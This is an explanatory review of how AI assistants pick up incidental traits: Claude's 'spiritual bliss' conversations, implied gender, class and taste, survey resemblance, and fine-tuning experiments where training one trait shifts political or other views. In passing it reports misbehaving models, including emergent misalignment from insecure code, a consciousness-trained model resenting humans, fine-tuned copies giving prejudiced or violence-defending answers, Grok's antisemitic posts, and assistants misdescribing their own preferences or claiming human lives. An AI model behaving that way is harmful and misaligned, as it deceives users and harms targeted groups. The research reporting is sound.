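A user who keeps returning to flatworms holds $a$ below 1, and at 0.8 the tone levels off at $5b$. Two copies that amplify each other push $a$ above 1, and at 1.2 the tone reaches about $13b$ after seven turns and almost $1{,}200b$ after thirty. These values of $a$ are invented, but they show how a small bias that is invisible in ordinary answers could dominate a long conversation between copies. They also fit Anthropic's observation that when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual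 content appeared.

If this account is right, the bliss shows the direction of Claude's bias but greatly exaggerates its size. The account does not explain why the bias is spiritual. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to training for compassion and openness, which would make the bias a carried-over trait, but a bias from the base model would compound just as well.

In *Claude Finds God*, the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish partly agree with the blog. Bowman thinks Claude learned during fine-tuning to take conversations in a warm, curious and open-hearted direction, and that doing this 50 times in a row leads to mantras and spiral emoji. Fish was not surprised that two copies of Claude talking to each other would go to some extreme, but had not expected them to reach the same one almost every time. Bowman also tried to prompt the apocalyptic prophecies that other people had obtained from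 such conversations, but mostly got bliss.

One of their interviewers objected that if each copy exaggerates the other's last message, the conversation should become ever more frantic, but these conversations eventually grew calm and ended in near silence. Fish agreed that the sequence of phases was interesting and did not fit a steady progression in one direction. The formula above doesn't account for the calm either, because its single quantity can only keep growing or level off.

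*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a post on an online forum, suggests that the bliss most likely comes from the way conversations develop. As two copies of Claude agree more, they have less left to say, and they may settle on simple statements that are hard to contradict, such as "everything is one". On this view, two models with no hippie traits could reach the same state.

The post also considers two other explanations, that Claude prefers bliss and that the bliss is a kind of breakdown. In a breakdown, two identical copies might lose track of which is which, or fall back on spiritual language because it requires less memory of the conversation. A reader favoured the preference explanation because Claude described the transcripts as joyful when Anthropic showed them to it. The post's author replied that calling a state joyful is different from steering towards it, and that Claude's choices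 in other tests suggest it would rather do something useful, such as design a cheap water filter. The reader also recalled, without being sure, that copies of a GPT model had drifted towards mathematics problems. If they did, the general dynamics of conversation cannot fully explain why Claude drifts towards bliss.

### The end of the bliss state

Later Claude models stopped reaching this state. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported on 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Of the conversations between copies of Opus 4.1, 32% ended in long exchanges of ecstatic affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. No conversations between copies of models from the 4.5 generation onwards ended this way.

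Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations with copies of itself, but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Copies of Opus 4.6 usually finished by exchanging single emoji. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies ended up going in circles about why they could not stop talking.

In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos Preview also scored lower than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for unprompted prayers, mantras and pronouncements about the cosmos. The company welcomed the change but worried that training might have suppressed expressions relevant to the model's welfare.

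Anthropic presumably went on training Claude to be kind, so kindness training alone does not seem enough to produce the bliss. A change in character training might have ended it, but that change would have to predate Opus 4.5, the first model for which Claude's constitution formed a large part of training. Copies of Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released two months earlier, already showed no bliss. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5* passes on another possible explanation, a conjecture that Sonnet 4.5's greater awareness of tests "may have killed the mood".

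Bowman says that comparisons between Claude models are far from controlled experiments, because the models differ in both the text they learned from and their later training. Outsiders also lack access to the base models, so they cannot test whether two copies of Opus 4's base model would drift towards bliss too when talking to each other.

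## Gender, class, nationality and taste in finished assistants

Developers have little reason to give an assistant a gender, a home town or a favourite beer. If its answers imply any of these, that may be a side effect of training it to have other traits.

Users and researchers draw out this implied identity in several ways. A direct question usually produces a reminder that the assistant is an AI. A forced choice between two options avoids this reminder, but one answer means little because even a model with no leaning has to choose. Questions about favourite films or animals bring out tastes, and researchers can give the model a survey and look for the people whose answers are closest to its own. Assistants also sometimes mention a wife or a former job unprompted.

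### Gender when the user insists

Voice assistants had stock replies about their gender before language models became popular. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) reports that in April 2021 all three assistants answered that they had no gender, and Siri compared itself to "cacti and certain species of fish".

When asked about its gender, Claude first answers that it is a genderless machine. Astral Codex Ten observed in 2025 that if the user insists, Claude says it feels more female than male, even though Anthropic gave it a man's name to break with female assistants such as Siri and Alexa. The blog attributes this answer to the secretary stereotype, but adds that the effect is not very strong and that ChatGPT seems to be an exception.

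That exception is a problem for the secretary explanation. ChatGPT does the same job as Claude, and OpenAI also trains it to be helpful, so the stereotype should affect both.

In small polls of newer models, the gender they chose depended heavily on the wording of the question. In *If you had to choose a gender*, a poll by the AI company Opper, all four models chose "female", including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In Opper's *Are you rather a boy or a girl?*, eight of eleven models chose "boy", including three Claude models. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 were in both polls, and chose "female" in the first and "boy" in the second.

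Coin tosses would often give results like these. Four coins all land the same way up with probability 1/8, and eleven coins split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3 with probability

$$2\times\frac{165+55+11+1}{2^{11}}\approx 0.23$$

"Boy" was also the first option, and most of the models that chose it called their choice arbitrary. A better test would repeat the question hundreds of times for each model, in many wordings and with the options in both orders.

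The models' stated reasons mostly concern software and names, and none involve secretaries. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the female option both times and cited the female voices of earlier assistants. Claude Fable 5 chose "boy" on the grounds that Claude is traditionally a man's name. In a further poll by Opper, Grok 4.1 Fast chose "man" and cited JARVIS, the male-voiced computer from the Iron Man films. GPT-5.5 came closest to the secretary theory when it called a female persona familiar for an assistant and linked it with empathy and patience. These explanations may not describe what produced the answers.

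People who use chatbots tend to see them as male. *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) found that people saw ChatGPT as male by default, but could see it as female when the researchers highlighted abilities people associate with women.

In a larger experiment, *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5 to write in one of seven styles, from very masculine (0) to very feminine (6). 1,060 American adults had three-minute chats with the models and rated each partner on the same scale. Models told to be neither masculine nor feminine were rated 2.73 on average, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. Because the models were following an instruction, this does not show how they come across without one.

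The same experiment partly supports the kindness argument. Models given feminine instructions wrote longer, more affectionate messages, with words like "aww" and "sweetie", while those given masculine instructions were brief and direct. If models associate warm writing with women, training for warmth should make an assistant's implied gender more female, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

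Developers want assistants to be both helpful and competent, but training for competence may lead a model to take on male stereotypes rather than female ones. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes research in which people described female voice assistants as "helpful" and male ones as having "got things done".

Models also show gender defaults when they invent other characters, but these defaults are not consistently female. Talking animals in AI-written children's stories are mostly male, according to research at the University of Washington (2026). In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models generated populations of imaginary people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced more women, two Llama models produced more men, and 29% of the people GPT-4o produced were non-binary. All of these models had been through assistant training, so training a model to be helpful does not by itself determine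 which gender it writes by default.

### Invented lives

Assistants sometimes write as if they had bodies. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". They also cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 said it had run code on its own MacBook. In another case they cite, a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They attribute such statements to the many human personas in the models' training text.

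That explains why the character is human, but not why it is a particular kind of human. Guive Assadi collected slips in which Claude mentioned having a Japanese wife who liked the supermarket chain Trader Joe's, having been a postdoctoral researcher and having lived in San Francisco. Assadi has never seen Claude introduce itself as a teenage mother or a long-haul truck driver, and describes the character as an idealized liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley, California.

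However, the slips do not describe one consistent person. Claude claimed to be Italian-American when the subject was Olive Garden, an Italian-style restaurant chain, and to live in Thailand when the subject was buying electronics there. The topic seems to have determined the kind of person Claude spoke as, much as it would for a base model continuing a forum thread. Many people who give advice about life as a postdoc have been postdocs themselves. The slips may therefore reflect who writes about each topic online at least as much as a stable character.

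Characters that models invent on request have a similar background. Those in *The Personality Trap* were on average 28 to 32 years old, lived mostly in big American cities such as New York and San Francisco, and usually had centrist or progressive politics. The two Llama models were again different, making 33% and 43% of their characters conservative. These characters are only indirect evidence about the Assistant, because a model can invent people who are unlike the Assistant.

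### Books, films and beer

Assadi also asked Claude for its favourite things. Its favourite books included *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, *The Remains of the Day* and the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. It named San Francisco, Kyoto and Amsterdam as its dream cities, a Subaru Outback as its car, and Orval, a Belgian Trappist ale, among its favourite beers. Assadi attributes these choices to the social background associated with the wording used in training. On this account, a company that trains a model to value "human flourishing" also teaches it to sound like the people who use that phrase, and those people tend to share certain tastes.

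This evidence is anecdotal, and Assadi chose it by hand. Some of the slips came from Twitter, and the favourites vary when someone repeats the question. The collection cannot show how often Claude gives these answers or whether other assistants give different ones.

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, measured taste in films with far more data. They gave eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Alibaba pairs of films and asked which one they preferred, 20,000 times per model. From the choices they estimated a strength $\pi$ for each of 200 films, so that film $i$ beats film $j$ with probability

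$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

A film with twice the strength of another should win two comparisons out of three.

*Spirited Away* and *The Godfather*, both on Claude's list in Assadi's collection, ranked highest across the eight models, while *Cars 2* and *The Angry Birds Movie* ranked near the bottom. In 66% to 88% of direct comparisons, the models chose films that critics admire but few people have seen over box-office hits that critics ignore. The larger model in each family favoured the little-seen films more. Jee and Shaw point out that art-house audiences are largely professionals and university graduates, who probably also write most of the text about these films.

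Much of the prejudice against hits disappears after accounting for ordinary viewers' opinions. Before adjustment, the hits scored 1.19 standard deviations below films with both critical and commercial success. After Jee and Shaw adjusted for each film's era, number of votes and average user rating on IMDb, the gap was 0.15. Models rank *Cars 2* low mostly because the public does. But after the same adjustment, the obscure acclaimed films scored 0.55 standard deviations above films with both kinds of success, which looks more like the taste of an educated minority.

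When Jee and Shaw asked models for recommendations for a general audience, the rankings correlated only weakly with the models' own preferences, at about 0.3.

Models' brand choices show a similar pattern, and the training stage that produces it is partly known. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about brands in 42 product categories. When asked to name a brand, the models usually gave the market leader. When Parikh asked for a recommendation and then for the one brand the model would pick, the most common answer changed in 26 of the 42 categories.

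| Category | Brand models name | Brand models pick |
|---|---|---|
| Beer | Heineken | Sierra Nevada |
| Coffee | Starbucks | Stumptown |
| Search engine | Google | DuckDuckGo |
| Supermarket | Walmart | Aldi |
| Electric car | Tesla | Hyundai |
| Fast food | McDonald's | Chick-fil-A |

A craft beer from California and coffee from a Portland roaster would suit Assadi's knowledge worker, but Chick-fil-A, whose owners are conservative Christians, would not.

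Parikh followed three open models through assistant training. Training on example answers mostly left the picks alone, but direct preference optimization raised the probability of the favoured brand over the market leader by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points. The preference data contained almost nothing about brands. In 260,000 comparisons used for OLMo 3, Parikh found three preferred answers that recommended one of the favoured brands. The effect went beyond shopping. OLMo 3 7B's probability of choosing pesto as a sauce rose from 5% in the base model to 67% after this stage, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. (When Parikh sampled the same model's answers about brands instead of reading off probabilities, the change came one stage later.)

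This is good evidence of trait entanglement, since training on other subjects changed the models' tastes, but it is weaker evidence about kindness. In half of OLMo 3's comparisons, the preferred answer simply came from a much larger model than the rejected one, so OLMo may have picked up the larger model's tastes along with its quality. GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tülu 3, another of the models, and training moved Tülu's picks 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o itself recommends.

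Some of a model's apparent tastes may not come from any character it has taken on. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 features of short answers, including length, alphabetical order and sound, and found that models had strong, repeatable preferences for some of them. A model might therefore favour a beer partly because of how its name sounds.

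The way an assistant edits other people's writing can also reflect class. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) asked people and models to correct the grammar of a note containing Pittsburgh slang such as "yinz". People kept the slang 76% of the time, while Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 always removed it. Three other models kept it at least 70% of the time, so assistant training does not always make a model remove regional dialect.

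### Octopuses and factory farms

Assistants most often name the octopus as their favourite animal. *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini chose it in 37 of 40 separate conversations. In a larger test of 22 models by Sean Harrington, which the post cites, octopuses made up only 37% of answers, dolphins 24% and dogs 12%.

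These favourites depend on the order of the questions, though the liking for clever animals is steadier than the choice of any one of them. When the same four assistants first had to name their second-favourite animal, they chose the octopus 11 times out of 12. Most then gave a crow or raven as their favourite and denied that they would have named the octopus if asked for their favourite first. Grok put the chance at zero, although it had named the octopus ten times out of ten when asked in that order. An assistant's explanation of its own tastes, or of its gender, therefore deserves little trust.

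According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic has noted that an interest in animal rights is Claude's most consistent personality trait. When researchers wanted a task that Claude might refuse, they asked it to help a factory farming company. The blog attributes both this interest and Claude's spirituality to a hippie-like character.

A simpler explanation for the model's concern for animals is that compassion covers them. In its constitution, Anthropic asks for "genuine care and ethical motivation" and avoids a fixed list of correct values. A model that extends this care to a caged hen is applying the target trait to a new case, which requires no stereotype about people who worry about hens. If Anthropic also trained Claude on examples about animals, concern for animals would itself be a target trait. Matters of taste are a better test of the persona argument because no target trait covers them.

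Models' concern for animals may also be shallower than its reputation suggests. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which leading models recognised statements that discriminate against animals but rarely condemned them. Such benchmarks score only a model's written answers. The travel study gives models the tools to act and finds that they would book a bullfight, which a hippie with strong views on animals would probably object to.

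### Whose survey answers a model gives

Early comparisons found that language models answer surveys like people in rich Western countries. Jee and Shaw cite Atari and colleagues (2023), among others, as having shown that models' outputs lean towards the views of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations.

Later studies used the World Values Survey and related data to identify which countries the models most resemble. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, a review by Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), describes two of them. In one, by Tao and colleagues, five GPT models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In the other, Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared seven models with 64 countries. The models came closest to the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and were furthest from Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh.

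Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, looked at social groups as well as countries. They took 47 questions from the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 30 countries had answered in 2023 and 2024, and put each question 20 times to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. If a person gave answer $a_q$ to question $q$, the model's most common answer was $m_q$, and the question had $R_q$ options, their agreement over $n$ questions was

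$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q}\left(1-\frac{|a_q-m_q|}{R_q}\right)$$

Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least, with an average difference of 0.09, or a little under half a step on a question with five options. Reweighting the samples so that every country had a similar mix of ages, incomes and education barely changed the differences between countries.

The models' answers also agreed more with those of educated, well-paid and white-collar Europeans. People who felt financially comfortable scored 0.04 higher on agreement than those who were struggling most. Nonreligious people scored higher than religious people, and Muslims scored lowest of all the social groups. Women scored only 0.01 higher than men.

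Most of this fits Assadi's picture of an educated, secular professional, but people living on farms or in the countryside agreed with the models more than people in big cities did.

Wightman and colleagues suggest that a few topics may explain part of the pattern. Some questions concern equality between men and women or tolerance of gay people, and most models either refused to answer these or supported equal rights. Training for harmlessness could produce those answers directly, and the model would resemble the groups that hold such views even if it had learned nothing about their incomes.

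The scores also depend on how extreme a model's answers are, because an answer in the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall agreement, at 0.745, but it tended to choose the middle.

Another method compares a model's ordinary replies with those it writes for a described person. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025), replies with no description were most similar to those for people who were middle-aged, white, native-born, centrist and atheist. Writers may seldom mention some of these traits, so adding them changes little. But if a model's character came from the stereotype of kind people, it should not resemble an atheist's, because people tend to associate atheism with immorality.

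### English text, developers and kindness

Two findings count against the idea that assistants simply reflect whoever writes most online. In the European data, people who spend the most time online agreed with assistants more than average, but so did those who spend the least. The film results also don't fit a simple effect of quantity, since people write far more online about blockbusters than about obscure classics. Particular kinds of text, such as reviews and academic writing, may still have an influence.

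Models often don't answer like Americans, though a strong American influence should make them do so. When asked to name a country, two thirds of the American students in an older study named the United States. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found that 105 models named it in two of 820 answers, and more often named Japan, France and Canada. In the study of everyday tasks, GPT-4o and Claude 3 put the day before the month in dates, while 70% of the American participants put the month first.

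Models also tend to favour northern European answers when they give advice. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose between answers rooted in ten regional cultures. They picked the Nordic answer 20% of the time and the Germanic one 12%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that on the World Values Survey's cultural map, Americans value self-expression less, and economic and physical security more, than people in Australia and the Nordic countries do.

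The developers' own social background could still explain this, because AI researchers in San Francisco are not average Americans and may have more in common with Swedes. If so, models from other places should differ, but Wightman and colleagues found similar group patterns in American, French and Chinese models. Czolgowski and Iyasele had three small models, from the United States, Poland and China, answer as people of various ages and backgrounds, and none did best on its home country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, was least accurate when imitating Chinese people. However, that experiment measured imitation, not the models' own answers. Companies in different countries also train on much of the same text and sometimes on the output of each other's models.

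These national comparisons don't test the effect of kindness, because they cover finished assistants without their base models. Parikh's census did include base models. When choosing among the 105 models' most common answers, each base model ranked the most common one overall first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Many of the shared answers therefore came from text prediction, before any assistant training, although preference training later changed which brands the models recommended.

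## Experiments that train one trait and measure another

Researchers can look for what makes a model lean one way by fine-tuning copies of it on data that differ in one respect, then asking each copy about subjects the data never mentioned. They have done this with economics, music, sports teams, bird names, truthfulness and warmth.

### Economics answers that changed opinions on crime

In the most thorough of these experiments, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on economics. They prepared 200 questions, such as what makes a good tax base, and gave each one a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose. They checked with keyword searches and by hand that the answers kept to economics. All of the material passed moderation, and a company could plausibly use such material to adapt a model for its finance staff.

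The researchers then questioned the fine-tuned copies on ten other areas, including criminal justice, the environment, health and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question $p$ in area $k$, the shift is

$$\Delta_k(p)=\bar{s}_k(p,\text{fine-tuned})-\bar{s}_k(p,\text{original})$$

where $\bar{s}_k$ is a model's average score over several answers to the same question. A negative shift is a move to the right.

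Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the right-leaning economics answers moved it by −0.32 on criminal justice, −0.25 on the environment and −0.13 on cultural taste, with an average of −0.20 across the ten areas. Fine-tuning it on the left-leaning answers moved it by an average of +0.19. Its answers about everyday matters such as food and vacations shifted too, but its answers to 46 control questions about hobbies, games and practical skills barely moved, so fine-tuning didn't simply push every answer in one direction.

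The balanced copy, which served as the control, moved right by about 0.05. Relative to that control, the right-leaning answers account for a shift of about 0.15 and the left-leaning ones for about 0.25.

A model that judges politics may have its own political lean, so Graham and colleagues added two tests without a judge. In one, the copies chose between a left-coded and a right-coded option on 159 questions. In the other, they answered 1,506 questions from Pew surveys, and the researchers calculated how much closer the copies' answers were to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. The original GPT-4.1's answers were 0.047 closer to those of Democrats.

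| Economics answers used in training | Average shift in judged answers | Left-coded options chosen | Closeness to Democrats minus closeness to Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, academic tone | −0.20 | 23% | 0.008 |
| Right-leaning, assistant tone | −0.13 | 27% | −0.002 |
| Balanced, academic tone | −0.05 | 60% | 0.034 |
| Left-leaning, academic tone | +0.19 | 84% | 0.072 |
| Left-leaning, assistant tone | +0.16 | 83% | 0.073 |

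The gaps in the last column look small partly because they average over many questions that hardly divide the parties. On a 2020 survey about guns, the left-leaning copy was 0.21 closer to Democrats, while the right-leaning copy was 0.03 closer to Republicans.

Some of the other training sets were even smaller. With 100 chatty answers about music, one copy learned to prefer country and another to prefer pop, indie and hip-hop. On the Pew questions, the country copy ended up 0.058 closer to Republicans, a bigger move than training on right-leaning economics produced. GPT-4.1 moved left by an average of 0.15 after training on 50 answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human resources consultant who emphasises diversity and inclusion.

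Those workplace answers are the closest the study comes to training kindness, because they consistently side with the struggling employee. But they also blame individual problems on unfair systems and give advice about pronouns, so the politics of a model trained on them could have come from that content rather than from the kindness.

The fine-tuned copies sometimes went far beyond ordinary partisan opinion. On eight open-ended questions about what the model thought of a group or topic, the original GPT-4.1 and the balanced copy never gave an extreme answer. The right-leaning economics copy gave one 28% of the time and the country-music copy 51%, mostly prejudiced generalisations about the group. The left-leaning economics copy almost never gave one, though it was more willing than the original to defend political violence when a question invited it to.

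The size of the effect depends on the model and on what else is in the training data. In Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, the judged answers of the right-leaning copy moved right by 0.04, while those of the balanced copy moved right by 0.06. By that measure, the politics of the right-leaning answers made no visible difference. There was a difference in the forced choices, where the right-leaning copy picked left-coded options 21% of the time and the balanced copy picked them 32% of the time.

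When the researchers mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary helpful ones, GPT-4.1's average shift to the left fell to 0.10 and its shift to the right to 0.02. They suggest that the rightward shift was easier to dilute because GPT-4.1 already leans left. Companies train their assistants on far more varied material, so a carried-over trait may be weaker in those assistants than in the experiment. The confidence intervals reflect variation between questions but not between training runs, so a second run on the same 200 answers could give somewhat different numbers.

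### Training compared with five examples in a prompt

A model can also pick up a manner through few-shot prompting, which puts a few examples in its instructions and leaves the model itself unchanged. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics answers and told it to continue in the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different selections of examples and compared the results with those from fine-tuning.

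On new economics questions, the right-leaning examples in the prompt produced a shift of −0.21, close to the −0.26 from fine-tuning. On the ten other areas, the prompt examples had less effect than fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples moved GPT-4.1 by only about −0.01 on average, against −0.21 for fine-tuning in the same comparison. Left-leaning examples moved it by +0.15, against +0.21 for fine-tuning.

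The researchers conclude that prompting is an easy way to predict which direction fine-tuning will push a model. Their figures support this for the left-leaning answers, but barely for the right-leaning ones. On criminal justice, the right-leaning prompt moved the model slightly to the left. Answers in the voice of a classical-music snob also moved the model slightly left when they were in the prompt, but slightly right when they were used for training. A developer could therefore put kind answers in a prompt, see no change in the model's religion or politics, and still get a change after training on them.

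The methods differed most on outputs that GPT-4.1's safety training normally suppresses. Fine-tuning can undo that training, but a few examples in a prompt do not.

### How much the tone matters

Developers usually want answers in a friendly conversational tone, so Graham and colleagues rewrote their economics answers in ChatGPT's usual style without changing the content. The judged shifts became smaller, especially on the right, where the copy gave extreme answers to the eight open questions 2% of the time, down from 28%. But the forced choices and the Pew answers hardly changed. The assistant tone seems to have made the copies express their opinions more mildly without changing most of those opinions.

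The balanced answers isolate the effect of tone better because they favor neither side. They moved GPT-4.1 to the right by 0.05 when written in academic prose and by less than 0.02 when written in an assistant's tone. GPT-4.1 may associate the dry prose of academic economics with the political right, regardless of the position expressed.

In a second test, the researchers wrote 100 accurate answers about food safety in a plain scientific style. A second version gave the same information in the voice of a polished wellness magazine, with talk of purity and wholesomeness. They trained a copy of the model on each version and scored the copies' later answers from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous). On religion and spirituality, the plain copy's score fell by 0.11 and the wellness copy's rose by 0.49. The wellness copy was also less likely to challenge users who described dangerous medical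 beliefs.

This comes close to the hippie that Astral Codex Ten imagined, who has both a gentle manner and an interest in spirituality. However, the wellness copy also moved by +0.27 on the control questions about hobbies and games, so roughly half of the change may be a general change of manner. The scale also measures credulity, so it can't show whether the copy moved towards Buddhism, Christianity or no particular religion.

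### Recognisable characters and unrecognisable ones

Training on sports team preferences gave a much less orderly result. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about a hundred examples each. Every example asked for the assistant's favourite team. The answers were teams from the American South for one copy and teams from coastal states for the other. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, and chose nine political questions in advance to test this. The models rated their support for things like gay marriage, immigration and the Republican Party from 0 to 9.

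Both copies moved away from the original model in similar ways. Both became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. The original model had put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. The copies spread theirs widely and sometimes gave the lowest possible rating to ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, which the original had rated 5.

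The two copies serve as controls for each other. They gave similar answers, so the region of the teams made little difference, and something common to both datasets must have caused the shift. Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to state opinions, which the original usually declined to do. They may also have become less coherent. When asked to explain a rating, they sometimes contradicted it or wrote nonsense, and one explanation of a rating on abortion mentioned taco ingredients. A third copy trained on favourite fruits would have helped separate these explanations from any effect of sport.

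A researcher who had tested only the Southern copy, and asked it only about guns, might have reported a successful prediction. Any study of kindness has the same risk if it doesn't include a second copy trained on something else.

Training on country music revealed a political character, while training on Southern teams did not. This is because the music answers contained opinions and a voice. They praised real instruments and complained about filthy lyrics, as one particular kind of person might. The sports answers contained only the names of teams, and 99 teams are too many to be one person's favourites, so the data pointed to a region but not to a kind of person who lives there. The two studies also used different models and settings, which may account for some of the difference.

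Old bird names, by contrast, are a very strong clue. In an experiment that Terry cites, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on these names, and it behaved more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

Bayes' rule suggests why. Suppose half of nineteenth-century naturalists would use a particular bird name, but only one modern writer in a thousand would. A single answer with that name multiplies the odds that its writer is from the nineteenth century by 500. If conservatives are only slightly more likely than other people to support a certain sports team, supporting it multiplies the odds that someone is conservative by barely more than 1. These figures are invented, but kind answers are surely more like the team example, because people of every religion and party give them.

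Training a model on a writing style can shift its political answers even when the text is mostly neutral in content. One researcher took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them to sound like Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini then rated almost all of the rewritten excerpts as politically neutral, and more of the rest as left-leaning than right-leaning. After training on them, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass Test. The shift was smaller when half of the excerpts were in Wallace's own words.

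The researcher proposed that assistants could lean left for a similar reason, if raters reward a style that models associate with the left. A reader objected that a character who is eager to help, direct and good at programming would more naturally stay out of politics and consider whatever the user suggested. Another reader asked whether GPT-4o-mini had passed on something besides the style. Researchers have found that one model can pass a preference to another through data as meaningless as lists of numbers, which is called subliminal learning. Repeating the experiment with excerpts rewritten by people or by an unrelated model would rule out that possibility.

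Raters' preferences in neutral conversations may be too weak a clue to their politics. A Stanford team trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on the preferences of raters from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each copy learned from about 600 pairs of answers from one country, all from conversations about neutral subjects. On international opinion surveys, no copy matched its own raters' country reliably better than the others. This is weak evidence against the idea that raters pass on their politics whatever they are rating, but a model with half a billion parameters may be too small to infer politics from such preferences.

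Bad behaviour in training data can also suggest a character. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code became broadly malicious, an effect called emergent misalignment. Others have since produced it with bad medical advice. Graham and colleagues could not reproduce it by putting examples of insecure code in a prompt, but they report a different outcome for consciousness. When Chua and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to say that it was conscious, it also expressed related attitudes, such as a belief that it deserved moral consideration (63% of answers) and resentment of humans (22%). Averaged over 20 such attitudes, the rate was 31.5% after training and 27.4% with ten examples in a prompt. Telling the model to pretend to be conscious produced a much cruder character than the examples did, with an average rate of 82.3%.

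Some training data suggest a character with mixed politics. The copy of GPT-4.1 trained to answer like a classical-music snob moved slightly left on the environment and clearly right on personal relationships. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the professor-like persona, which doesn't fit neatly on the left or the right.

Other changes don't correspond to any human character. The copies trained on right-leaning answers also became more likely to turn right at an imaginary fork in the road and to stir clockwise. They chose the right-coded direction about 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and about 41% for copies trained on left-leaning answers. Conservatives don't stir differently from other people, but the political and physical senses of "right" share a word, and that seems to be enough to connect them in the model.

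### Grok in July 2025

The same process seems to have happened outside the laboratory in July 2025, when a new version of xAI's assistant Grok called itself "MechaHitler", made antisemitic posts and wrote violent fantasies about a political commentator. xAI later published part of the instructions Grok had been given, which described it as "maximally based and truth seeking", unafraid to offend the politically correct and sceptical of mainstream authority. "Based" is a common term of praise in right-wing internet culture. A few weeks before these posts, Elon Musk had asked people on Twitter to reply with politically incorrect facts for training Grok.

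Guive Assadi tried to reproduce the failure with a base version of Llama 3.1, which had no assistant training. Assadi gave it xAI's published instructions and sample conversations that drew on the replies to Musk's post. Assadi also changed the assistant's name to "Grak" and the company's to "XYZAI" in the prompt, to keep training data about Grok from influencing the answers. Llama gave answers much like Grok's on the same subjects.

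According to Assadi, the instructions and replies suggest a crude stereotype of someone extremely online and extremely right-wing, and any competent writer could guess what that person would say about Hitler. The imitation shows that text prediction is enough to produce such answers from this material. It doesn't show that xAI's version failed for the same reason, since outsiders don't know whether xAI trained on the replies.

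The case also differs from training on harmless economics because many of the replies to Musk were openly offensive, which gave Llama direct examples to follow. Running the prompt again without those replies would show how much the word "based" and the other instructions contributed. The published instructions also included a request for neutrality, which did not prevent the outcome.

### Truthfulness as the target

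In 2024, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements, a trait close to the honesty developers want in an assistant. The models usually also preferred left-leaning statements. The result has strengths as evidence that the training caused this preference, but it also has a gap.

The researchers built their reward models from Pythia, a family of open base models whose training text is publicly known, using versions with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. None had earlier training on human preferences, so raters' politics cannot explain the result. They trained each size on four datasets of true and false statements and repeated every run with five different splits of the data. Larger models usually leaned further left.

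The political items removed from the training data made up about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others. They included 35 science questions about climate change.

Fulay and colleagues did not train comparison models for a goal other than truthfulness, so they leave open whether training for truth produces more political bias than training for other goals. Christian and colleagues have shown that reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on, so a reward model built from Pythia might prefer left-leaning statements after training on almost anything. Fulay and colleagues could have trained a second set of models to prefer longer statements or statements about cats. If those leaned just as far left, truthfulness would not be the cause. Another possible cause is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements in the test, made the left-leaning ones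 more persuasive.

### Warmth as the target

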